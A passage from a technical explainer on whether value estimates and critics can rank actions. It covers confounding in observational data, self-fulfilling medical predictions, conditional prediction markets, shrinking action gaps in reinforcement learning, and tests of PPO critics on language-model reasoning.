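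| Number of attempts | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 22.6% (2%) | 79.9% (2%) |
| Always 64 | 47.6% (100%) | 85.4% (100%) |
| Set by original scores | 22.8% (2%) | 79.9% (2%) |
| Set by recalibrated scores | 46.2% (64%) | 83.7% (23%) |

The original scores were good enough to choose among 64 answers but useless for setting the budget. They put the chance of success at 99% or more on nearly every problem, so the budget for those problems was only one attempt. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also found that uncalibrated scores were too tightly bunched to guide a budget.

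The recalibrated scores were based on deliberately low estimates of each chance, so some of the difference may come from that caution rather than from calibration. Using these scores also saved little on harder competition problems, which still took more than 90% of the full budget.

### Planning over several steps

The value of an early action depends on the state it leads to, so a planner has to compare estimates from different states. Suppose a critic gives these estimates for the two actions available in each of two later states.

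| Action now | True values in the next state | Estimates in the next state |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Second | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.5 |

The critic ranks the actions correctly in both later states. But a planner may value each current action by the highest estimate in the state it leads to. It then compares 0.6 with 0.7 and takes the second action, which is worse by 0.1. The error of 0.2 is harmless in the second state because both actions there share it. One step earlier, it affects only one of the two actions, so the planner ranks them in the wrong order.

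If both later states were overvalued by 0.2, the errors would cancel at the earlier step too. But the planner could still choose wrongly if it were able to stop and take a certain reward. For example, it would turn down a sure 0.65 to reach the first state, which is worth 0.6 but valued at 0.8.

The mistake arises only if the earlier estimates are calculated from later ones, either by looking ahead or by training on targets like those of Q-learning. A critic that scored the two early actions directly could rank them correctly no matter how wrong its estimates were for later states.

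Reward shaping also shifts action values by an amount that depends on the state, but leaves the best actions unchanged. If it lowers all the values in a state by 0.2, it also adds a reward of 0.2 for entering that state (without discounting), so the earlier choice stays the same. A critic's error has no matching reward to offset it, so it can change the earlier choice.

Estimation errors that grow during a task could distort the decision to continue. Barkan and colleagues asked ten language models to estimate their chance of success after each step of long software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they went on. The experiment didn't give them the option to start again, but a model with this tendency would probably persist too long with a failing attempt, because it would overestimate its chance of success more for the half-finished work than for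 a new attempt.

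## Can estimates that fit past outcomes rank actions that were not taken?

People often learn value estimates from records of past choices. A record shows what happened after the action someone took, but not what would have happened after the alternatives. If people chose different actions in different kinds of cases, estimates can fit the record perfectly and still rank the actions wrongly.

### Two averages that are easy to confuse

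For an action a and a case with known features x, there are two averages:

- the observed average, E[outcome | a was taken, x], over the past cases with features x in which someone took a;
- the causal average, E[outcome if a were taken | x], over all cases with features x, whatever anyone did in them.

Checking a value estimate's calibration against a record tests whether it matches the average outcome in the cases where an action was taken. A choice between actions depends on the average outcome each action would produce if it were taken in every case, including those where it was not. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, define confounding as a difference between these two averages.

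Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients, half with mild cases and half with severe ones. Intensive treatment is better for both groups. Doctors gave it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Treatment | Recovered, mild cases | Recovered, severe cases | Recovered, all who got it | Recovery rate if everyone got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 95% of 100 | 60% of 400 | 67% of 500 | 77.5% |
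| Standard | 90% of 400 | 40% of 100 | 80% of 500 | 65% |

A model that isn't given the severity of each case will estimate a 0.67 chance of recovery with intensive treatment and 0.80 with standard treatment. Both estimates match the record exactly, but they rank the worse treatment first. If the hospital followed them and gave everyone standard treatment, its overall recovery rate would fall from 73.5% to 65%.

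The observed difference of −0.13 is the sum of two parts. Intensive treatment raised the chance of recovery by an average of 0.17 among the patients who got it. But those patients were sicker. With standard treatment, 50% of them would have recovered, compared with 80% of the other group, a difference of −0.30.

The doctor who compared a familiar treatment with a new one had the correct average for each, but here the averages are wrong for the decision. Joint calibration covers both actions in every case, including the action nobody took, so it would require estimates of 0.775 and 0.65.

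No one could detect the mistake from the totals. If the doctors had assigned treatments by tossing a coin, recovery rates of 67% and 80% would mean that standard treatment really was better. The data would be the same in both situations, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two.

Adding severity to the model's inputs would solve the problem in this example, because the model could then compare cases of similar severity. In general, the inputs must include everything that affected both the choice and the outcome, and each action must have been taken in some cases of every kind. A chess program's records meet the first condition if the program chose its moves from the board position alone and the records include that position. Medical records may not meet it, because a doctor may choose a treatment partly by how ill the patient looks and not write that down. *A Review of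 Causal Decision Making* (2025) notes that most decision methods in reinforcement learning rely on assumptions like these, though researchers don't always state them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a research project tested whether computer models could identify pneumonia patients who would be safe to treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients in the test data died. Among the roughly 30% that each model ranked as most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

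But every patient in the data had been in hospital, so the models estimated V(s), the chance of survival under the hospitals' usual policy. The decision to send someone home depends on Q(s, home), the chance of survival if that patient is sent home. Cooper and colleagues wrote that the predictions would need careful validation, preferably in randomised trials.

One of the project's systems, which learned simple rules, found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their risk fell below the average. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit could have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher. The evidence for that higher risk is medical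 knowledge, because the data included nobody treated at home.

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. Like the networks, it had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. They could have corrected the networks too, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

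Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model whose parts can be inspected individually. It too treated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with those conditions also get earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed investigating further before removing or redrawing those parts of the model. Such a correction would probably lower the model's measured accuracy on similar hospital records, because the asthma patients in those records did survive more often.

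The uncorrected pattern is useful for some purposes. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* gives the example of an insurer that wants to set prices and reserve money for future care. It needs to know how many patients will survive with the treatment they usually get, so it should use the observed average.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model's predictions can also change which patients get treatment, and so change the outcomes later used to check the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses a hypothetical cancer centre to show that the resulting harm can go unnoticed. The centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects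 to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now treating the wrong patients.

The table adds illustrative figures, with equal numbers of patients in each group. The model predicts six-month survival from the centre's past records.

| | Model's prediction | Before the model was in use | After |
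|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% (treated) | 70% (treated) |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% (treated) | 20% (untreated) |
| Survival, all patients | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| AUROC | – | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The policy has caused deaths, but the model now appears better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors because the patients with poor predicted outcomes are doing even worse.

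A falling AUROC can also be a sign of success. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks in 40% of one group and 10% of another, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves that group's risk. The AUROC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. Someone who judged the model by this score might withdraw it.

In the cancer example, calibration does worsen after deployment, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past records stays calibrated after deployment only if no patient's treatment changed, or if it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. They conclude that a model that remains calibrated was of no use for choosing treatments. This result applies to models that make one prediction per patient under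 usual care. A model that correctly predicted survival both with and without radiotherapy (40% and 20% for fast-growing tumours) could change the centre's decisions and remain accurate.

Retraining the simpler model on the new outcomes would restore its calibration, but patients with fast-growing tumours would still go untreated. The model would now predict 20% survival for them, which would seem to confirm that treating them is futile.

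The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations within those limits, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, and some did harm even when the treatment's effect was similar in both groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't document a real case of harm, but they note that doctors use predictive scores to avoid overtreating lung cancer patients with a poor outlook. They recommend monitoring patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy, and ideally running a trial that gives the model to a random subset of clinicians.

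### Markets that forecast each option

A prediction market produces forecasts by letting people bet. If a contract pays £1 when an event happens, its price is an estimate of the event's probability. To compare two options, an organiser can run a conditional market for each and refund all trades in a market if its option isn't taken. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* discusses futarchy, a form of government invented by Robin Hanson in which the prices in such markets determine the decisions.

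Critics argue that conditional market prices are observed averages. People with high vitamin D levels have a much lower risk of death, partly because they tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less often. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out that a market on someone's death should therefore have a lower price when it is conditional on a high vitamin D level, even if vitamin D does nothing. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight likewise warns that careless conditional markets have all the problems of observational studies.

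Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to replace the chief executive. The company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and the board will find out which before it decides, but traders won't. A new chief executive would raise the chance of meeting the sales target from 0.8 to 0.9 if the company is healthy, and from 0.2 to 0.3 if it is in trouble. The board will replace the chief executive 90% of the time if the company is in trouble and 10% of the time if it is healthy.

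| Option | Market price | Chance of meeting the target if the board always took this option |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Keep | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Both prices are perfectly calibrated, since the contracts that aren't refunded pay out 36% and 74% of the time. But they make the better option look far worse, because replacing the chief executive is a sign that the company is in trouble.

Some defenders of futarchy reply that prices don't have to equal causal averages as long as the better option has the higher price. That is true, but in this example the worse option has the higher price. A stronger reply is that the bias comes from the board's private knowledge, so it should disappear if the board promises to follow the market.

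Information that reaches the market late can still cause problems. Suppose the market will choose which of two coins to flip, and a contract on the chosen coin pays £1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, with a 40% chance of two heads. Most traders must bid early, but there is an 80% chance that someone will then inspect coin B and trade on what they find.

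If the inspector finds that coin B has two tails, its price collapses, the market picks coin A, and the early bidders on coin B get their money back. They lose money only if nobody inspects coin B and it has two tails. An early contract on coin B is therefore worth £0.77, more than the £0.60 for coin A, although coin B is less likely to land heads. If nobody inspects coin B, the choice depends on the early bids, and the market flips coin B, the worse coin.

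That happens only a fifth of the time. Overall, choosing by the market gets heads 69% of the time, compared with 60% for always flipping coin A, so the market is still worth using. The error would also shrink if traders could revise their bids until the last moment, because they would see that no inspector had come.

Refunds create a separate problem, because a false bid costs nothing if its market is later cancelled. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* reports a proof by Othman and Sandholm that experts can profit from this. Suppose option A has a price of 0.50 but a true chance of success of 0.80, while option B is correctly priced at 0.85. An expert who only buys A gets a refund, because the organiser chooses B. If the expert also sells enough of B to push its price below A's, the organiser chooses A instead. The expert then makes an expected profit of up to 0.30 per contract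 on A, and the false trades on B are cancelled. This works only if nobody corrects B's price before the market closes.

Choosing at random some of the time can fix both problems. The company's board could commit to deciding by lottery in 1% of cases and have the contracts pay out only in those cases. A random choice would carry no information about the company's health, so the prices should be 0.60 for replacing the chief executive and 0.50 for keeping them. The board could use these prices to decide in the other 99% of cases. Lying would also become costly, because the lottery might pick any option.

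Deciding at random means the organiser must sometimes take an option it believes is worse, which is hard to accept when the decision is important. Traders also have little reason to research a contract that will probably be cancelled, unless it pays much more when it isn't. An organisation with 1,000 open questions could reduce this second problem by drawing one question at random, making that decision randomly, and cancelling the markets on the rest. Traders could then use the same money to bet on all 1,000 questions.

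### When a biased estimate still picks the right action

Like other miscalibrated estimates, observed averages can still lead to the right choice. Fernández-Loría and Provost give the example of a firm that wants to send an offer only to customers who would become at least 1 percentage point more likely to buy if they received it. The firm's decision for each customer depends only on whether the estimate reaches that threshold.

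They argue that biased data can even lead to better decisions than an experiment. Experiments are expensive and often small, so their estimates are noisy, while ordinary business records are plentiful. The table gives an example with normally distributed errors for a customer whose true effect is 0.03, so the firm should send the offer.

| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error (root mean square) | Chance of the right decision |
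|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment, unbiased | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 84% |
| Large record, slightly too low | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 98% |
| Large record, much too low | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 16% |
| Large record, too high | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.021 | Over 99.99% |

The estimate that is too high has a larger typical error than the experiment's, but it almost always leads to the right decision because its bias moves it away from the threshold. For a customer on whom the offer has no effect, however, the same bias of +0.02 would make the estimate average 0.02, and the firm would wrongly send the offer 98% of the time.

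An upward bias does less damage if it grows with the effect. If every estimate were too high by two-thirds, an effect of 0.03 would still become 0.05, but an effect of zero would stay zero. Only customers with effects between 0.006 and 0.01 would, on average, be wrongly placed above the threshold. Fernández-Loría and Provost think this kind of bias may occur in advertising, where firms target likely buyers and the adverts may also work best on them. They leave the exact conditions to future work.

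A model may not need to estimate the effects of actions to rank them well. Fernández-Loría and Provost tested this on data from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown adverts to a random 85% of about 14 million users. One model estimated how much an advert would raise each user's chance of a conversion, such as a purchase. The other predicted only the chance of a conversion without an advert, and they trained it on the remaining 15% of users. They ranked new users with each model and calculated how many conversions would result from showing adverts to those at the top. The model that predicted only conversions without an advert did at least as well at every level of spending.

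This is because the users most likely to buy were also those whom adverts influenced most, and buying is easier to predict than the effect of an advert. In customer retention, where an offer can backfire, similar models have performed poorly. A firm that targets the customers most likely to leave may miss those an incentive would persuade to stay.

The Criteo result only concerns which users to put first when a budget is limited, not which action is best for one user. You can't tell from a user's predicted chance of buying without an advert whether the advert is worth its cost. The comparison also relied on Criteo's random assignment to measure the adverts' effect.

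The observed averages can still rank the hospital's two treatments correctly when the bias is moderate. They were in the wrong order when 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones got intensive treatment. If the shares had been 60% and 40%, the recovery rates would have been 74% with intensive treatment and 70% with standard treatment. The observed advantage of 4 percentage points would have been much smaller than the true 12.5, but intensive treatment would have correctly ranked first. If the two shares add up to 100%, as they do in both cases, the order is right as long as fewer than about 65% of severe cases get intensive treatment.

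Someone who has only the totals can't tell whether the bias is small enough. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* therefore calls sound estimation of effects a "safeguard" for decisions. Fernández-Loría and Provost agree that such estimates are important for evaluating decisions, even when the decisions can be made without them.

Knowing how people chose can sometimes settle the question without an experiment. If the hospital knows that sicker patients tended to get intensive treatment, and that nothing else pushed the comparison the other way, the bias must make that treatment look worse than it is. An observed advantage of 4 points then means a true advantage of at least 4 points, apart from sampling error. If standard treatment had come out ahead, the same knowledge wouldn't show which treatment was better.

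## Why is ranking harder when outcomes lie far in the future?

Even estimates from a fair experiment can fail to rank actions if each action has only a small effect on the final outcome. The more distant the outcome, the more other things influence it. If a result is the sum of 200 independent and equally important influences, some of them choices and others chance events, each accounts for 0.5% of the variation in the result. An estimator can then predict the result well from the situation alone, yet provide almost no information about the effect of the next action.

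Wang and colleagues report that a network trained with Double DQN on the Atari game Seaquest had an average action gap of about 0.04 across the states it visited, less than 0.3% of the average state value of about 15. Errors that shift the values of all the actions in a state equally cancel out, as they did in TD-Gammon, but an error of 0.04 in one action's value alone can change the choice. Wang and colleagues note that a little noise in training can reorder the actions and make the policy switch abruptly. Both averages come from the network's own estimates, so the true gaps may differ.

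### Explaining 99.6% of the variation without ranking anything

Suppose the true values of states have a standard deviation of 0.3. Within each state, the effects of the actions average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.02, whatever the state is worth. The variances are 0.09 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.0904. An estimator that returns the exact value of the state and ignores the action explains

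0.09 / 0.0904 = 99.6%

of the variation in true values. It is also calibrated, because the effects of the actions average zero among cases with the same estimate. But it gives every action in a state the same number, so it can't rank them.

A second estimator might get the effect of every action exactly right but misjudge each state by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would explain only 89% of the variation yet still pick the best action every time.

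The difference is even harder to see in real outcomes. If each case ends in success or failure and half of them succeed, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. The estimator that ignores actions explains 36.00% of this variance, while a perfect estimator would explain 36.16%.

The same arithmetic affects training, because critics usually learn by minimising squared error. A network that starts by predicting the overall average can remove 99.6% of its avoidable error by learning the values of states, and only the last 0.4% by learning the effects of actions. So a language-model critic that predicts success well still needs a separate test of how it ranks actions.

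Distant outcomes also contain more noise, because everything that happens between the action and the outcome adds to it. Suppose a shop's daily profit varies independently from day to day with a standard deviation of £100, and a decision raises today's profit by £10. That effect is a tenth of the noise in today's profit, but only a hundredth of the noise in the total over 100 days, which has a standard deviation of £1,000. The shop would therefore need 100 times as many trials to detect the effect equally reliably from the 100-day total.

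### Shorter time steps shrink the gap

Baird (1993) points out in *Advantage Updating* that one wrong action in a long sequence of good ones often hardly changes the total, while states that are far apart can have very different totals. When a controller makes decisions more often, each choice lasts for less time and usually has less effect. In continuous time, the action values contain no information about which action is best.

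Baird's test problem shows how this happens. A controller moves a point along a line by choosing its velocity u, and at position x it incurs cost at the rate x² + u². Without discounting, the lowest possible total cost from position 1 is 1. Standing still there for a short time Δt leaves the point where it started and adds Δt to the total cost, so it is worse than the best action by Δt. This difference is 0.1 with time steps of 0.1 and 0.0001 with steps of 0.0001, while the value of the state, which is the negative of its lowest total cost, stays close to −1.

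Baird's method, advantage updating, learns the value of each state and the advantage of each action separately. It measures advantages relative to the best action and divides them by the length of the step:

A(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − highest Q in state s) / Δt.

Standing still at position 1 then has an advantage of −1, however short the step is. Baird counted how many training steps each method needed to learn an accurate policy.

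| Length of time step | Q-learning | Advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |

Baird tuned the learning rate of Q-learning more carefully than that of his own method, so the comparison did not favour his method. But the problem was very simple, and both methods used formulas that could represent the right answer exactly. Harmon, Baird and Klopf (1994), in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, report a similar result for a harder problem, where advantage updating converged whatever the length of the time step, while Q-learning failed to converge as the steps became small.

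### Discounting and mistakes that can be undone

A discount factor γ close to 1 gives distant rewards almost full weight. Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, show that this can also make action gaps collapse. Suppose that rewards are never negative and that an agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. After even the worst action, it can still travel to the best state and carry on from there. The mistake costs it at most a delay of D + 1 steps, so

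largest gap ≤ (1 − γ^(D+1)) × value of the best state.

The limit applies to the gap between the best and worst actions, so the gap between the best and second-best can't exceed it either. If D is 10 and the best state is worth 1, the limit is 0.69 at γ = 0.9, 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

The gap vanishes only if the value of the best state stays bounded as γ approaches 1, for instance because there is a single reward for finishing a task. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) stresses this condition and recommends treating such tasks as episodes that end, without discounting. If the agent can keep earning up to 1 per step indefinitely, the upper bound on the gap levels off near D + 1, which is 11 in this example. The gap still shrinks relative to the values, which can reach 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

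Actions that can't be undone don't follow this pattern. In one of Lehnert and colleagues' examples, an agent moves once, either left for a reward or right for nothing, and can never come back. The gap between the two actions' values equals the reward at every discount factor.

Lehnert and colleagues also trained neural networks on a game in which an agent collects fruit on a 25-square grid. They gave the networks the exact value of all 1,386,375 possible states, so the training data contained no noise. Agents that followed the networks' estimates still did worse at very high discount factors (γ). The smaller network deteriorated much faster than the larger one once γ reached 0.8. Small gaps are a plausible cause, but Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge others, such as the difficulty of optimising the networks during training.

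Lowering the discount factor isn't a simple solution, because the same networks also did badly at low values of γ, where the value of a fruit fades within a few squares. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether small gaps between action values explain such failures and found that they don't, whether measured in absolute terms or relative to the state's highest action value. The paper suggests instead that low discount factors make the gaps too uneven across states.

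A low discount factor can also misrepresent the task. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth only 0.005 now, so a policy that never reaches the goal seems to lose almost nothing. Singh and Yee (1994) point out this danger in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*.

### How much small errors can cost

Singh and Yee work out the most that an agent can lose by trusting inaccurate estimates. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the action's true value, assuming the best possible actions afterwards. An agent that always picks the highest estimate then loses at most

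2ε / (1 − γ)

in total. As with approximately calibrated estimates, errors of up to ε can cost at most 2ε in a single decision. The agent could lose this much at every step, and the discounted sum 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) equals 2ε/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the limit is 200 times ε, and an agent can lose that much. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.98, and its choice affects nothing else. The best policy is worth 100, so the true action values are 100 and 99.98. If both estimates are 99.99, each is off by only 0.01, but the actions tie. An agent that always breaks the tie the wrong way gets 98 instead of 100, so an error of 0.01% in the estimates leads to a loss of 2%.

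The same limit of 2 would be useless if values were probabilities of success, since the loss could never exceed 1. The limit is also hard to apply, because calculating ε requires the true values. Singh and Yee offer a substitute for ε called δ, the largest difference between an estimate and the figure obtained by looking one step ahead. Since ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), the limit becomes 2δ/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000 times δ at γ = 0.99.

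Agents often do far better than this. Farahmand (2011) explains in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* why they can perform almost optimally with inaccurate estimates. If each error is smaller than half the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, the best action still gets the highest estimate. When errors are at most ε, the agent can therefore choose wrongly only in states where the gap is 2ε or less.

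Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the estimates are off by at most 0.01. The agent can make mistakes in only 2% of states, and each mistake loses at most 0.02 in value. The average loss is then at most 0.0004 per step, or 0.04 in total at γ = 0.99, compared with a worst case of 2. This assumes the agent's choices don't lead it unusually often to states with small gaps.

Halving the errors would cut the limit on the loss to a quarter, because it halves both the share of states at risk and the loss from each mistake. More generally, Farahmand proves that if the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c × t^ζ, the limit shrinks in proportion to ε^(1+ζ). The proof covers decisions between two actions. In his example, he calculates action values over many rounds for an agent that moves along a chain of 500 states. When the largest error had fallen to a tenth,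 the loss had fallen to about a seventieth.

This protection disappears if nearly all the gaps are small. In the choice between rewards of 1 and 0.98, every gap was 0.02, so errors of 0.01 put every decision at risk.

### Are mistakes cheap when the gap is small?

For a single decision, poor ranking matters little when the gap between the actions' values is small, because a wrong choice then loses little. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes how a small gap makes choosing the wrong action more likely but limits the regret.

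But the gap measures the value lost by one mistake followed by the best possible actions, and an estimator that ranks the wrong action first once will probably do so again. Suppose each careless action has a 0.5% chance of ruining a 100-step task, and a careful one never ruins it. One careless step lowers the chance of success by half a percentage point, but 100 careless steps lower it from 100% to 61%. Farahmand's proof relies on the general result that a policy's total loss equals the discounted sum of its one-step losses along the path it follows.

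The average gap can also be small even when a few gaps are very large. Suppose the agent can undo a mistake in 99 out of 100 decisions, so the gap in each is 0.01. In the remaining decision, the wrong action is irreversible and the gap is 0.80. The average gap is 0.018. The table compares two estimators over 100 such decisions.

| | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions right | 99 of 99 | 50 of 99 |
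| Irreversible decision right | No | Yes |
| Top-choice accuracy | 99% | 51% |
| Total regret | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The second estimator picks the best action only slightly more often than chance, but it loses less value than the first. Real estimators may tend to resemble the first, because rare decisions provide few training examples.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* accounts for this by training a policy with each mistake weighted by its gap, so the irreversible mistake would count 80 times as much as an ordinary one. The gaps are estimated, though, so the weighting won't help if the estimates don't reflect that an action is irreversible.

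### Estimating differences directly

Separating the value of the state from the effects of the actions, as Baird did, is the idea behind the dueling network of Wang and colleagues. The first layers of the network process the image from the game. The network then splits into two streams, one of which outputs a single number V for the state, while the other outputs a number A for each action. It combines them as

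Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − average of A over all actions in s.

If the average A weren't subtracted, adding 5 to V and subtracting 5 from every A would give the same estimates, so training couldn't determine V and A uniquely. Subtracting the average removes this ambiguity without changing the order of the actions. The design also makes V faster to learn, because every training example updates it, whichever action the agent took.

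The two streams learned to use different information. Wang and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen affected each stream's output in the driving game Enduro. V depended on the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the score, while the advantages depended mainly on cars immediately ahead.

Across 57 Atari games, the dueling network's median score was 152% of a human player's, compared with 133% for an ordinary network of similar size, and it did better in 43 of the games. Results for individual games were erratic. In Seaquest, the dueling network scored 50,254 and the original Double DQN scored 16,453. But when Wang and colleagues also made both networks replay surprising experiences more often during training, the dueling network scored 932 in Seaquest, compared with 26,358 for the ordinary one.

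Higher scores also don't prove that the dueling network ranks actions better. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to more accurate state values, which also improve the targets used in training. They compared estimates with exact values in a simple maze, where the dueling network learned faster with 10 or 20 actions but not with 5. However, they measured squared error, which can fall a lot without any improvement in how the actions are ranked.

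Separate outputs also do not change the training objective. In the example with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.02, a dueling network whose advantages were all zero would still explain 99.6% of the variation.

Another approach, advantage learning, widens the gaps by changing the training targets. It lowers each action's target by a fraction α of the difference between the highest current estimate in that state and the action's own. Once learning converges, every gap is 1/(1 − α) times its true size, so with α = 0.9 a gap of 0.02 becomes 0.2. An error of 0.05 in each estimate could reverse the original order but not the new one. The estimates for all but the best actions are too low by design, which sacrifices calibration to protect the ranking. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents a family of update rules that widen gaps without changing which action is best, and reports significantly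 better performance in experiments.

Widening the gaps between action values too early can reinforce a mistake. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) compares advantage learning with the standard method on a short chain of states that has a tempting immediate reward at one end. Advantage learning eventually produced an average gap of 163.33, against 1.65 for the standard method. But it took 138 rounds instead of 78 to reach the best policy, because it favoured the immediate reward early on and the resulting errors accumulated.

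## How well do trained value models rank actions when someone checks?

Since 2024, several research teams have tested directly how well critics rank actions, instead of assuming that a critic that predicts success can also choose. The critics often did little better than guessing. Most of the tests follow the same steps:

1. Return to a state from an earlier attempt at a task.
2. Sample several actions that the policy might take there.
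3. Take each action and play on to the end many times, so that the share of successes estimates Q(s,a).
4. Compare the critic's order with the measured order.

For a language model solving a maths problem, the state is the text so far, so researchers can return to it by feeding that text back to the model. In a simulated household without randomness, they can return to a state by replaying the same actions from the start. Most of these critics estimate the value of states, so an action's estimated value is the critic's value for the state it leads to, plus any reward on the way.

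The language models in these tests had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results may not apply to critics built on much larger models.

### Rollouts can blur the true order

The measured order is itself uncertain. Suppose someone measures the success rates of two actions with the same number of rollouts for each and discards ties, as Gao and colleagues do. The table shows how often the better action has the higher measured rate.

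| True chances of success | 3 rollouts per action | 256 rollouts per action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 53% | 68% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 63% | 99% |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 85% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 96% | Over 99.99% |

If the true gaps are about 0.1 and each action gets three rollouts, even a perfect critic would be expected to agree with the measured order only 63% of the time.

### A critic that predicted well but chose badly

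*VinePPO*, first posted in 2024, examined critics from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains a critic alongside the policy. The largest model was DeepSeekMath 7B, and the main test was MATH, a set of competition math problems. The researchers ran 256 rollouts from each reasoning step to estimate its true value, with a standard error of at most 0.03.

Guessing finds the best of five possible next steps about 20% of the time. The critic stayed near that rate for most of training and improved only slightly. Yet its explained variance was 0.7 to 0.9 across the models and datasets, which the researchers took as a sign of a well-trained critic. A critic can reach such figures from the values of the states alone.

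Estimates from only nine rollouts per step, the default in the method *VinePPO* proposes, consistently identified the best of the five steps with high accuracy, so noise in the rollouts doesn't explain the poor result. The steps must often have differed enough for a better estimator to identify the best one.

Many of the critic's mistakes may have done little harm, because most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of solving the problem, though a few change it a lot. In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the task is to find g(4). The model set out to calculate f(4) instead of the x for which f(x) = 4, and its chance of success fell by 0.6. *VinePPO* doesn't report regret, so the total harm from the critic's mistakes is unknown.

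PPO still improved the models, partly because it didn't need the critic to rank steps. In the best settings found, PPO scored each step by the final result minus the critic's estimate for the state before that step, so the estimate served only as a baseline.

The proposed method replaces the critic with rollouts and scores each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. On MATH, the 7B model matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer training steps, and a 1.1B model in 9 times fewer. Both also took less time overall, although the rollouts made each training step slower. This is good evidence that the critic was limiting training, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better ranking, because the two methods also use their value estimates differently.

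### Decisions far from the outcome

A critic may rank actions less accurately the further a decision is from the end of the task. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested PPO critics on ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks that Gao and colleagues use, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It split the decisions into three equal groups by the number of steps remaining. Both explained variance and pairwise accuracy fell from the group nearest the end to the farthest, where accuracy approached chance. Accuracy generally improved during training, but not steadily.

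Some of this decline may come from the measurement. Actions early in a task often affect the outcome less, so rollouts are more likely to put them in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues don't state how many rollouts they used for each action, so readers can't work out how well a perfect critic would have done on the farthest decisions.

*VinePPO* reports that its critic's average error grew as the reasoning went on. It suggests that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. The two findings seem opposed but are compatible, because explained variance depends on how much the true values vary as well as on the size of the errors.

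| | Standard deviation of true values | Typical error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the task | 0.15 | 0.10 | 56% |
| Late in the task | 0.40 | 0.20 | 75% |

In this made-up example, the typical error doubles, but explained variance still rises because by then most attempts are clearly heading for success or failure. The tasks also differ, so the critics may have behaved differently in maths and in household games.

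### How 57% accuracy can go with a large gain

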